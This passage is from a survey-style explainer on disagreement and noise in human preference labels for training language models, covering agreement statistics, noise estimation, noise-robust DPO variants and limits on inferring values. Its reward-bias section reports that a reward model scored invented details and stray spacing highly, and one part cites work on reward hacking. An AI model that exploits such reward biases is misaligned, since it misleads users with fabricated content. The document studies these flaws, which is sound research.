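A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two annotators pick each of the two options equally often and agree on 80% of pairs, the result is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Weighted versions treat a large difference on a rating scale as worse than a small one, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

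Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) report in *GRASP* that disagreement could reach 40% in early work on training language models from human preferences. Disagreement often can't be seen in later datasets. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major collections from 2022 contain only one label per pair of replies, either from a single annotator or combined from several. To investigate the disagreement behind such labels, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had students on a graduate course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 collection. Two students judged each pair, and they gave the same verdict (the first reply, the second or neither) on 59% of pairs.

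Newer datasets collect several labels per item. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels in two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to HelpSteer2 with more than 40,000 pairs. Other papers give figures for narrower judgements: *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) for replies in dementia care, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) for persuasive arguments, and *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) for harmful replies.

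| What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two replies, Anthropic data from 2022 | 2 | kappa 0.40 | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| Better of two replies, MultiPref | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Helpfulness of two replies, HelpSteer2 before filtering | 3–5 | weighted kappa 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Better of two replies, HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering | 3 kept out of 3–5 | weighted kappa 0.89 | Wang and colleagues |
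| Better of two replies in dementia care | 3 | alpha 0.59 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* |
| More persuasive of two arguments | several | alpha 0.12 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Harmfulness of a reply | 17 | alpha about 0.80 | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* |

The agreement figure for HelpSteer3-Preference, which is much higher than the other preference figures, describes only the labels that remained after filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels per pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This kind of rule raises agreement even when labels are random. With only two options, five coin flips always include three that match, so the kept labels would be unanimous. The team also credits strict recruitment and quality control, which may well have helped. But Dsouza and Kovatchev raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64 just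 by dropping the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. Filtering removes accidental errors and real differences of opinion, but it keeps every pair on which annotators make the same mistake.

Even a large group of raters can disagree with experts. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and their majority verdict differed from the in-house safety experts' verdict on 34% of the conversations. With that many raters, independent mistakes would almost never change the majority verdict unless opinion was almost evenly split. Most of the disagreement probably has another cause, such as a different reading of the guidelines, knowledge the raters lacked, or a different view of what is safe.

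Replacing crowdworkers with language models may improve agreement without solving this problem. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares both with other human coders on texts from 14 research papers. Crowdworkers' agreement with the coders had an average alpha of 0.20, and language models' had an average of 0.33. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models also agreed with each other more than people did, which they think may indicate a shared bias.

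### Do people agree with themselves?

Dsouza and Kovatchev had students judge the same pairs of replies twice, once by choosing between the two and once by rating each separately from 1 to 5. A student's two answers favored opposite replies on 12% of the pairs. Two different students using the same format gave opposite answers on 14% of pairs with ratings and 19% with direct choices. One person who switches format therefore contradicts herself nearly as often as two people disagree, so a good part of the disagreement between people may not come from stable differences between them.

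Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused large disagreements in one format also did so in the other. This instability is fairly close to random noise, because little about the pair itself predicts it. But a new format may also change what people pay attention to, so some of the instability may not be random.

### What do annotators disagree about?

Besides slips, two labels can differ because the request or the instructions are unclear, because one annotator knows something the other doesn't, or because the two want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators clearly disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these pairs by apparent cause. The table lists the eight most common causes. Its columns add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

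| Subject of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In one unclear request, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one reply the model introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while in the other it showed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request. The category for errors covers false statements and other faults in the replies, which some annotators miss or consider minor, so it mostly reflects differences in annotators' knowledge and care.

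Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve individual preferences or unclear requests, and that treating them as simple noise is a mistake. But none of their ten categories is for slips, such as misclicks. The researchers looked for a plausible reason in the text of each pair, and the text can't show that someone misclicked. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair whose replies differ in length, the disagreement looks like one about length. The proportions are therefore better evidence of what people could disagree about than of how rarely they slip. Sorting the disagreements also took judgement, and the kappa between the researchers was just under 0.6.

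Most of the common causes concern style, but safety ratings seem to reflect deeper differences. If people disagreed about safety only because of slips, it wouldn't matter who the raters were. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this by comparing the agreement within a demographic group to the group's agreement with everyone else. They then shuffled the raters' demographic profiles at random to see how large a difference chance would produce. For some groups, the difference was larger than chance would explain, both in ratings of chatbot safety and in ratings of offensive social media comments.

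In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts for harm. The researchers predicted the ratings significantly more accurately when they adapted the predictions to each rater, which wouldn't happen if the differences between raters were pure noise. They deliberately chose prompts likely to divide people, so the result can't show how common such differences are in ordinary data.

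### Should developers remove disagreement or keep it?

Whether a minority label is an error depends on what the developers wanted to know. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) separates prescriptive datasets, where annotators apply one set of guidelines, from descriptive ones, where they use their own judgement. It classes OpenAI's 2020 data on summaries as prescriptive because the data came with a detailed account of a good summary, and Anthropic's 2022 data as descriptive because crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. An annotator who ignored OpenAI's guidelines therefore made an error, whereas Anthropic had asked for annotators' own ideas of helpfulness, including unusual ones.

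Removing disagreement between annotators is easiest to justify when a question has one right answer. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place labelling tasks on a scale from counting how often a name appears in a document to recognising sexist language. If two people count differently, they can check who is wrong. But no set of guidelines fully defines sexist language, and insisting on consistent labels can backfire. Kraus and Kroll cite UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and tried hard to make their labels agree, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

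Xu and colleagues go further and argue that datasets should preserve disagreement for its own sake, because people's values differ. They call legitimate disagreement *human label variation*, and describe how researchers first discarded it as noise and later used it to improve their models. They would still remove labels caused by misclicks or misread instructions, and they recommend that developers publish every annotator's label instead of a single verdict.

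Both sides therefore need a way to tell a mistake from a considered minority view. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still follow a valid line of reasoning to it. To find unreasonable labels, they give a language model a text with its label and have it label the text again. If the model doesn't repeat the label it was given, they treat that label as suspect. In data on emotions and on moral concerns such as loyalty and equality, models failed to repeat combined labels more often than the labels of individual annotators. Merging people's judgements may sometimes create a label that fits nobody's reading. However, the test would miss an error that the model shares with the annotators, because it relies on the model to judge what is reasonable.

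Combining labels also hides disagreement from reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and still by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. Reward models trained on every individual label were also bad at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

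The choice between these positions matters less for honesty than for style. Disliking long answers can be a legitimate preference, but an invented date is wrong no matter how many people like the reply.

### What else do annotators reward?

Researchers can find errors that annotators share by checking which features of a reply raise its ratings. Hosking and colleagues had separate groups rate replies for assertiveness and for overall quality, and found a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings. The correlation alone doesn't establish a bias, because good replies may tend to be assertive. Annotators also missed factual errors in authoritative replies, which is stronger evidence of bias.

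The same study found other signs that annotators don't judge qualities separately. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Annotators also marked more factual errors in replies that answered a different question, although they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick general impression, which then influences every specific judgement.

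Length is harder to classify because annotators favour longer replies on average, but length is also the most common subject of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. A reward model can learn the average preference, while the individual differences around it act more like noise. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people also favoured replies that agreed with the user.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for unwanted preferences in a trained reward model without deciding in advance what to look for. They chose Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Their method has four steps:

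1. A language model reads sample replies with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score.
2. Another language model rewrites replies to add one feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The researchers measure how much the score changes, and how often a separate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the rewritten reply.
4. A language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the test starts again.

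A feature counts as a bias if it raises a reply's score even though the judge usually prefers the reply without it. Of the 17 candidates in the final test, 10 clearly met this standard. In the oddest case, found in one round of the search, putting three spaces between the words of replies about politics raised the score by an average of 0.41, while the judge preferred those replies only 3% of the time.

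A related test is more worrying for honesty. The researchers added specific, invented details to answers about events that had never happened. This raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a predicted chance of about 93% that annotators will choose the altered answer.

These results come from one reward model and artificial prompts, with another model as the judge. They also don't show which biases began with the annotators. People's trust in authoritative replies could explain the reward for invented details, but human preference is unlikely to explain the reward for triple spaces, which hardly anyone likes. None of the ordinary replies in the test contained triple spaces, so the reward model had probably seen few relevant labels and extrapolated badly.

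### Real errors are harder to ignore

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested completely random errors in marking names in news articles. At similar noise levels, these did far less harm than real errors or simulations of them. The average score was 91.4 out of 100 with random errors, 76.9 with simulated errors, and 74.4 with real ones. Even stopping the training at the best moment, chosen using correct answers, raised the average by less than one point.

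Their crowdsourced labels also give a rough idea of how many errors people share. Majority voting left a noise level of 36.6%. When the researchers instead used the correct label wherever at least one crowdworker had given it, the noise level fell to 15.3%. About two-fifths of the noise therefore came from cases where no crowdworker gave the correct label. Some of this could be coincidence if only a few people labelled each sentence.

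Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, simulated annotators by training image classifiers of varying quality and using their mistakes as label errors. The simulated labels resembled human labels more closely than randomly flipped ones did. At the same error rate, the simulated errors usually did more harm than random flips in tasks with two options, such as telling cats from dogs. They usually did less harm in a task with 100 categories, because most mistakes confused similar categories, such as two kinds of mammal. Most preference labels are a choice between two replies, so the two-option result is probably the relevant one.

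### Which real noise resembles random noise?

Wentworth's argument assumes errors that a model can't predict from the item. Slips fit that description best, along with a person's changing verdicts on two nearly equal replies. Differences in taste come close, provided that developers assign annotators to pairs at random and the model never learns who supplied a label. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two replies, each label is like the toss of a slightly weighted coin to the model, even if every annotator has a firm opinion. Overlooked factual errors, a common misreading of the instructions and trust in unhedged replies don't fit, because a model can predict them from the item.

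We can't tell from an agreement rate how much of the noise is random, because low agreement may come from random mistakes or from firm but opposing tastes. Estimating a noise rate from agreement requires further assumptions about how annotators' errors are related.

The available evidence suggests that random noise falls mainly on pairs where annotators don't share an error, although it would be more useful on pairs where they do. Hosking and colleagues collected five labels for each of 200 pairs and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a reply refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether its facts were right, since a refusal is obvious and facts take effort to check. If hedging is as easy to spot as a refusal, real labels are noisier about accuracy, which honesty depends on, than about the surface features that mislead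 annotators. In the calculation for an ideal learner, that pattern left almost no usable range.

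## How can the structure of the noise be estimated and corrected for?

The simplest way to get from an agreement rate to an error rate is to assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose two annotators each choose the wrong reply with probability η. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − η)² + η², which gives η = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

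If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, their error rate η is about 16%. An error rate of 84% would produce the same agreement, so we also have to assume that annotators are right more often than not.

For more than two options, Bucarelli, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Inter-rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, derive the error rate from Cohen's kappa, κ. If all C options are equally common and every wrong option is equally likely, then

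η = (1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ)

The students who relabelled Anthropic's pairs had a kappa of 0.40 with three possible verdicts, which would mean an error rate of about 24% if every difference in taste were counted as an error.

Independence often fails because some pairs are harder than others. If annotators are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half, they're wrong 25% of the time but agree on 75% of pairs, and for that agreement rate the formula gives an error rate of only 15%. Errors that annotators share are worse, because they don't lower agreement at all. In the honesty example, two annotators agree on 82% of pairs, which gives η = 10%, although 13.2% of the labels are wrong.

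### Three annotators

We can't tell from two annotators' agreement which of them is more careful, but a third annotator makes this possible. We can record each verdict as +1 for the first reply and −1 for the second. Each verdict is the right answer multiplied by +1 if the annotator is correct and −1 if the annotator errs. This multiplier averages a = 1 − 2η, where η is the annotator's error rate. If we multiply two annotators' verdicts on the same pair, the right answer cancels out. If their errors are independent, the product averages a₁a₂, which is also their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate. A formula in *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) implies that this average equals the two annotators' correlation and their kappa when both options are equally common.

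Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

- a₁a₂ = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48
- a₁a₃ = 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32
- a₂a₃ = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4. The error rates are therefore 10%, 20% and 30%, and finding them required no labels known to be correct. With 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves the estimate for annotator 1 by two or three percentage points, and halving that variation takes four times as many pairs.

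### The Dawid–Skene model

Real projects have many annotators who each label different items, often with more than two options. Most methods for this build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes that every item has one right answer, which nobody has recorded. It describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to choose each label for each possible right answer. It also assumes that, given the right answer, annotators make errors independently of one another.

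Neither the answers nor the tables are known, so the method estimates them in turn. This is called expectation-maximization:

1. Guess the right answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label for each answer. Also count how common each answer is.
3. For every item, multiply how common an answer is by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they gave. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.
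4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that, of the three annotators above, annotator 1 picks reply a and the other two pick reply b. These labels have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if a is better, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if b is better. A majority vote would record a win for b, but the model gives b only a 51% chance of being better.

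*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that this kind of estimation often leaves fewer wrong labels than majority voting, though it takes much longer to run. A poor starting guess can also lead it to a poor solution. Later versions add a difficulty parameter for each item, which accounts for annotators all guessing on the hard pairs.

### Errors that depend on the right answer

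A single error rate is enough for preference pairs if the replies appear in random order, since annotators have no reason to err more often when the first reply is better. Judging replies one at a time requires a separate rate for each correct label, because an annotator might call 5% of honest replies dishonest but 40% of dishonest replies honest. A *transition matrix* records these rates for the whole dataset, with one row for each correct label and one column for each recorded label.

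One way to estimate the matrix is to find anchor points, items whose right answer is beyond doubt, and count how often annotators gave them each label. If there are none, researchers often use the items that a trained model is most confident about. They can also use a set of items with trusted labels.

Bucarelli and colleagues' 2023 method needs only a table of how often two annotators give each combination of labels. If all annotators have the same symmetric transition matrix and the options are equally common, this table is proportional to the matrix multiplied by itself. Scaling the table so that each row sums to 1 and taking its square root therefore gives the matrix. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the scaled table has rows (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). Its square root has rows of about (0.84, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.84), so the estimated error rate is again about 16%.

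The researchers then apply step 3 of the Dawid–Skene loop and train a model on the resulting probabilities instead of on single labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs that had each been labelled by three crowdworkers. A pretrained network reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for majority voting. In the 2026 paper, the advantage in the same comparison was only 0.5 percentage points (74.1% against 73.6%). It was larger (73.6% against 68.2%) on photographs of rubbish labelled by six annotators who were simulated to make independent errors.

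A transition matrix also doesn't account for differences between items with the same true label. It can represent that annotators let 40% of dishonest replies pass, but not that the ones they let pass are the unhedged ones. When Gu and colleagues used simulated annotators whose errors depended on the item, correcting the training objective with a transition matrix did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

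### Finding individual wrong labels

Other methods search for individual wrong labels so that someone can check them. *Confident learning* uses a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often one label is recorded when another is correct. It then flags the items whose recorded label looks unlikely.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared confident learning with a simpler method. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on part of a dataset, then ranked the remaining items by how low a probability the models assigned to the recorded label. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged label. For IMDB film reviews, the crowdworkers rejected 41% of the labels flagged by confident learning and 69% of those flagged by a group of three language models. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 51% and 66%.

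These percentages, known as the method's precision, depend on a generous definition of error, which counted a label as wrong unless at least three of the five workers confirmed it. Of the 1,310 film reviews that confident learning flagged, the workers agreed on a different label for only 183, or 14%. Many of the others were probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

Chong and colleagues also tested how well the method finds errors that a majority of annotators make. They used tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech. When the errors came from individual crowdworkers, 5% of the labels were wrong, and 66% of the labels the method flagged were wrong. When the errors came from the crowd's majority verdict, 20% of the labels were wrong, but only 48% of the flagged labels were. The method was about 13 times as precise as picking labels at random in the first test and a little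 over twice as precise in the second. Chong and colleagues explain that people's real mistakes depend on the text, so a model trained on the labels learns the mistakes too.

A language model that has never seen the labels avoids this problem. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), four models, including GPT-4, judged whether short texts were consistent with their sources. The researchers averaged the models' answers, and two of the paper's authors rechecked every item where the average differed from the recorded label. Between 6% and 21% of the labels in each of four datasets were wrong. The recorded label was wrong in a little under half of all disagreements, but in more than two-thirds of those where the models were over 95% confident. Current models are much stronger and may well do better.

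Reversing the training labels that the models confidently rejected worked better than deleting them, and improved a smaller model trained on the corrected data by up to 4%. But the true error rates could be higher than Nahum and colleagues' figures, since nobody rechecked the items on which the models agreed with the label. If a language model shares the annotators' preference for unhedged replies, it will confirm the mistakes that preference causes.

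### Predicting errors from who made them

Projects often have information about how a label was produced, such as who gave it, how experienced that person is and how long they took. Gu and colleagues use this information in a Label Quality Model. The model learns from a subset of items that have both an ordinary label and a correct one, and predicts the correct label from the item, the ordinary label and the annotator's features. They then apply it to the rest of the data and train on a blend of its predictions and the original labels.

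In the experiments, 10% of the training items had correct labels. The method often beat ordinary training that used the same correct labels, especially when the other labels were very noisy. However, networks simulated the annotators, and features such as the number of rounds each network had trained stood in for experience.

Unlike the methods based on agreement, this one can correct an error that every annotator makes, because the correct labels reveal it. But those labels have to include enough examples of the error. In the honesty example, correct labels for a random tenth of the 1,000 pairs would cover only about four of the 40 troublesome ones.

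### A loss that cancels random flips

If the noise rate is known, a developer can correct for it without finding any particular wrong label. Write L(a, b) for the ordinary training penalty on a label that prefers reply a to reply b. The noise-corrected penalty that Chowdhury and colleagues use for DPO is

((1 − η) × L(a, b) − η × L(b, a)) / (1 − 2η)

It counts the recorded preference more than fully and subtracts some of the penalty for the opposite one. To see why this works, suppose a really is better. With probability 1 − η the label prefers a, and the penalty is as above. With probability η the label prefers b, and L(a, b) and L(b, a) swap places. On average, the terms in L(b, a) cancel and the rest is

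((1 − η)² − η²) × L(a, b) / (1 − 2η) = L(a, b)

because (1 − η)² − η² equals 1 − 2η. The corrected penalty is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over the random flips is exactly the penalty on the correct label.

The price is that single labels have more influence, especially near one half:

| Noise rate η | Weight on the recorded preference | Weight on its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 |
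| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 |

Both terms push the model towards the recorded preference. At η = 0.49, each label therefore pushes an undecided model 50 times as hard as in ordinary training, and almost half the time in the wrong direction. The pushes balance out only over a very large dataset. Small errors in estimating η also matter more at high noise rates. A developer who assumes 0.12 when the true rate is 0.10 over-corrects by about 3%, but one who assumes 0.47 when it is 0.45 over-corrects by a third.

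The corrected penalty on a single label also has no lower limit, because the subtracted term keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the recorded preference. A large model that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep reducing the penalty by becoming more certain of every label, including the flipped ones.

### Weighting each label by its reliability

The corrected loss treats all labels alike. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead gives each label its own weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the label reports the true preference. At a weight of 1 the label counts fully, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as the opposite preference. The method starts with ordinary DPO. It then lowers the weight of labels that the trained model's predictions strongly contradict, trains again with the new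 weights, and repeats. Labels that the predictions match or only mildly contradict keep their full weight.

The first test of this used simulations with a simple linear model. Between 10% and 40% of the labels were flipped, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives average errors. The overall error measures mistakes in both the direction of the learned preferences (what the model favours) and their strength, while the direction error measures only mistakes in direction.

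| Training method | Random flips: overall error | Random flips: direction error | Feature-dependent flips: overall error | Feature-dependent flips: direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| Training on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |

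The noise correction makes preferences stronger but doesn't change their direction. This is expected because random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. When the flips depend on a feature, the main problem is the direction of the preferences, and reliability weights close only about 6% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on correct labels.

The weights work much better when annotators get easy pairs wrong. In simulations that flipped labels only on clear-cut comparisons, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels, and 91% of its flags were correct.

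When each pair of replies has only one label, flipped labels can't be reliably corrected if annotators are closely divided. Suppose 40% of annotators would choose reply b without any flips, and the recorded label is b. It could be a flipped vote for a or a genuine vote for b. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible detector is wrong about such pairs 40% of the time, even if it knows the exact strength of the true preference. Finding every flip among 50,000 labels would require the replies in each pair to differ by about 11 points in the Bradley–Terry model, so that only about one annotator in 50,000 would choose the worse reply. Collecting several labels per pair would ease these limits.

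Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They then used a reward model to compare its replies with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the model won 34.5% of these match-ups when trained with ordinary DPO, 40.0% with noise-corrected DPO and 55.1% with the reliability-weighted version.

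Finding the flipped labels probably doesn't explain this success. The method flagged less than a third of them, and at least half of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO, another recent method, did about as well, even though its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so they may mostly help by keeping the model from fitting any label too closely. A Skywork-V2 reward model judged the replies. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a strong preference for invented details in that series of models, so a higher win rate doesn't mean the replies were more honest.

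*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual words, or parts of words, within a reply. The ideal weights depend on how likely each label is to be flipped, which is unknown, so the method uses the model's own probabilities as a substitute. The paper analyses a constant flip rate and one that approaches one half as the two replies get closer in quality. Neither noise model describes pairs on which most annotators are wrong.

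### Should developers merge the labels?

When several people have labelled each item, a developer can merge their labels into one or train on all of them separately. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches theoretically, for ordinary training and for two methods designed for noisy labels, one of which is the corrected loss. They found that keeping the labels separate is better when the noise rate is high or each item has few annotators.

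An example with three annotators shows why. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which may justify having a third as many labels. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, so merging gives up two-thirds of the labels for little gain in accuracy. Wei and colleagues compare upper limits on the error rather than the errors themselves, and they assume independent annotators with identical error rates.

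An ideal learner that knows each annotator's error rates never gains from merging their labels into one, because the merged label contains no information that the separate labels lack. Merging also discards who voted for what and whether the vote was unanimous or narrow. This favours keeping the labels separate for preference data, where agreement is low and each pair usually has only a few annotators.

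### What happens to the errors that remain

All the methods that use only the labels bring a model closer to what annotators would typically choose. In the honesty example, suppose a faulty interface flips 30% of the labels at random, in addition to the annotators' own slips. Nine annotators in ten prefer the false reply "Yes, it prevents colds", but after the flips only 66% of the labels favor it. A reward model trained on these labels scores the false reply about 0.7 points above the honest one. The noise-corrected loss restores the difference to 2.2 points. It also restores the lead of the honest reply about the unreadable file, so the correction strengthens the annotators' mistaken preferences as well as their correct ones. Removing the annotators' own slips as well would widen the annotator model's lead over the honesty model from 3.2 percentage points to 4.

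Methods that judge each label by whether it agrees with the trained model's predictions can do more direct harm. On the 40 troublesome pairs, about 36 labels favour the less honest reply, and only four favour the honest one, all because of annotator slips. A reward model that has learned the annotators' habit predicts the opposite of those four labels, so reliability weighting may discount or even reverse the only correct labels in the group. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in their linear model. If feature-dependent flips pull the initial fit towards a wrong direction, the reweighted fit stays near that direction.

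## Can labels alone separate values from errors that all annotators share?

Suppose five annotators label the same 1,000 pairs of replies. They make no random errors, but they all choose the wrong reply on the same 50 pairs. Dawid–Skene and similar methods estimate error rates from disagreement. Because these annotators never disagree, the methods would rate all five as perfect and accept the 50 wrong labels as correct.

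Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no other analysis of the scores can do better without further assumptions. They write judge j's score for a reply, apart from fixed offsets, as q + e_j, where q is the reply's real quality and e_j is the judge's error. Let h be any pattern that averages zero over the replies, such as a bonus for unhedged replies and an equal penalty for hedged ones. If the real quality were q + h and each judge's error were e_j − h, the scores would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the judges overrate unhedged replies or those replies really are better.

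Adding more judges doesn't remove the errors they share, because averaging only reduces errors that differ between them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine members of a panel of language models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Discarding inconsistent answers doesn't help much either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% of language-model judges' errors occurred where their answers were highly consistent, so this filter would keep those errors.

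### Contradictions reveal some shared errors

An annotator who accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this to find shared errors without correct labels. They had 15 open language models judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the method can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

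Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a false one that contradicts it. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. Someone who doesn't know which claims are true can prove at least 6 shared errors, because both models accept contradictory claims in those pairs, but can't detect the other 4. Gorbett and colleagues show that this count is the best possible lower limit without assumptions about which claims are true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

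Labels alone probably can't reveal that the preference for unhedged replies is an error. An annotator who thinks "Yes, it prevents colds" is the more honest reply will presumably also call the other reply less honest, so the two answers will be wrong but consistent with each other.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether mixing different kinds of annotator reduces shared errors, using pairs of models. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, but this made little difference to how often both were wrong. The researchers used two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. With one, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

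### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

The same problem affects any attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores the possible actions in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. For an annotator, R might be honesty, and p would be everything that turns valuing honesty into a click on a reply.

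Even if an observer already knows a person's behaviour perfectly, so that more data can't help, behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed behaviour.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both p and R. They compare the intended explanation with four others that predict exactly the same behaviour:

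| Explanation | What the planner does | What the reward function favours |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | pursues the reward with human biases | what the person values |
| Indifferent | produces the observed behaviour regardless of reward | nothing |
| Perfectly rational | picks the action with the highest reward | whatever the person does |
| Perfectly anti-rational | picks the action with the lowest reward | everything the person doesn't do |
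| Sign-flipped | pursues the opposite of the reward, with human biases | the opposite of what the person values |

Any explanation must contain enough information to produce the behaviour. The indifferent, rational and anti-rational explanations contain little else, so no explanation can be much shorter. The sign-flipped explanation only adds two minus signs, which cancel out, to the intended one. Under this explanation, someone who tries to be honest and sometimes fails is instead trying to mislead people and usually fails. An AI system that accepted it would work against everything the person wants.

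Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the intended explanation is longer than the first three alternatives because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could make any one explanation very short.

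### Why is bias worse than noise?

If people were rational apart from random slips, simplicity would work much better. Armstrong has illustrated the difference with a simplified buyer who values a keyboard at $25, give or take a few dollars of random noise. If someone first asks for the last two digits of the buyer's social security number, s, the buyer's average offer becomes

¾ × $25 + ¼ × s

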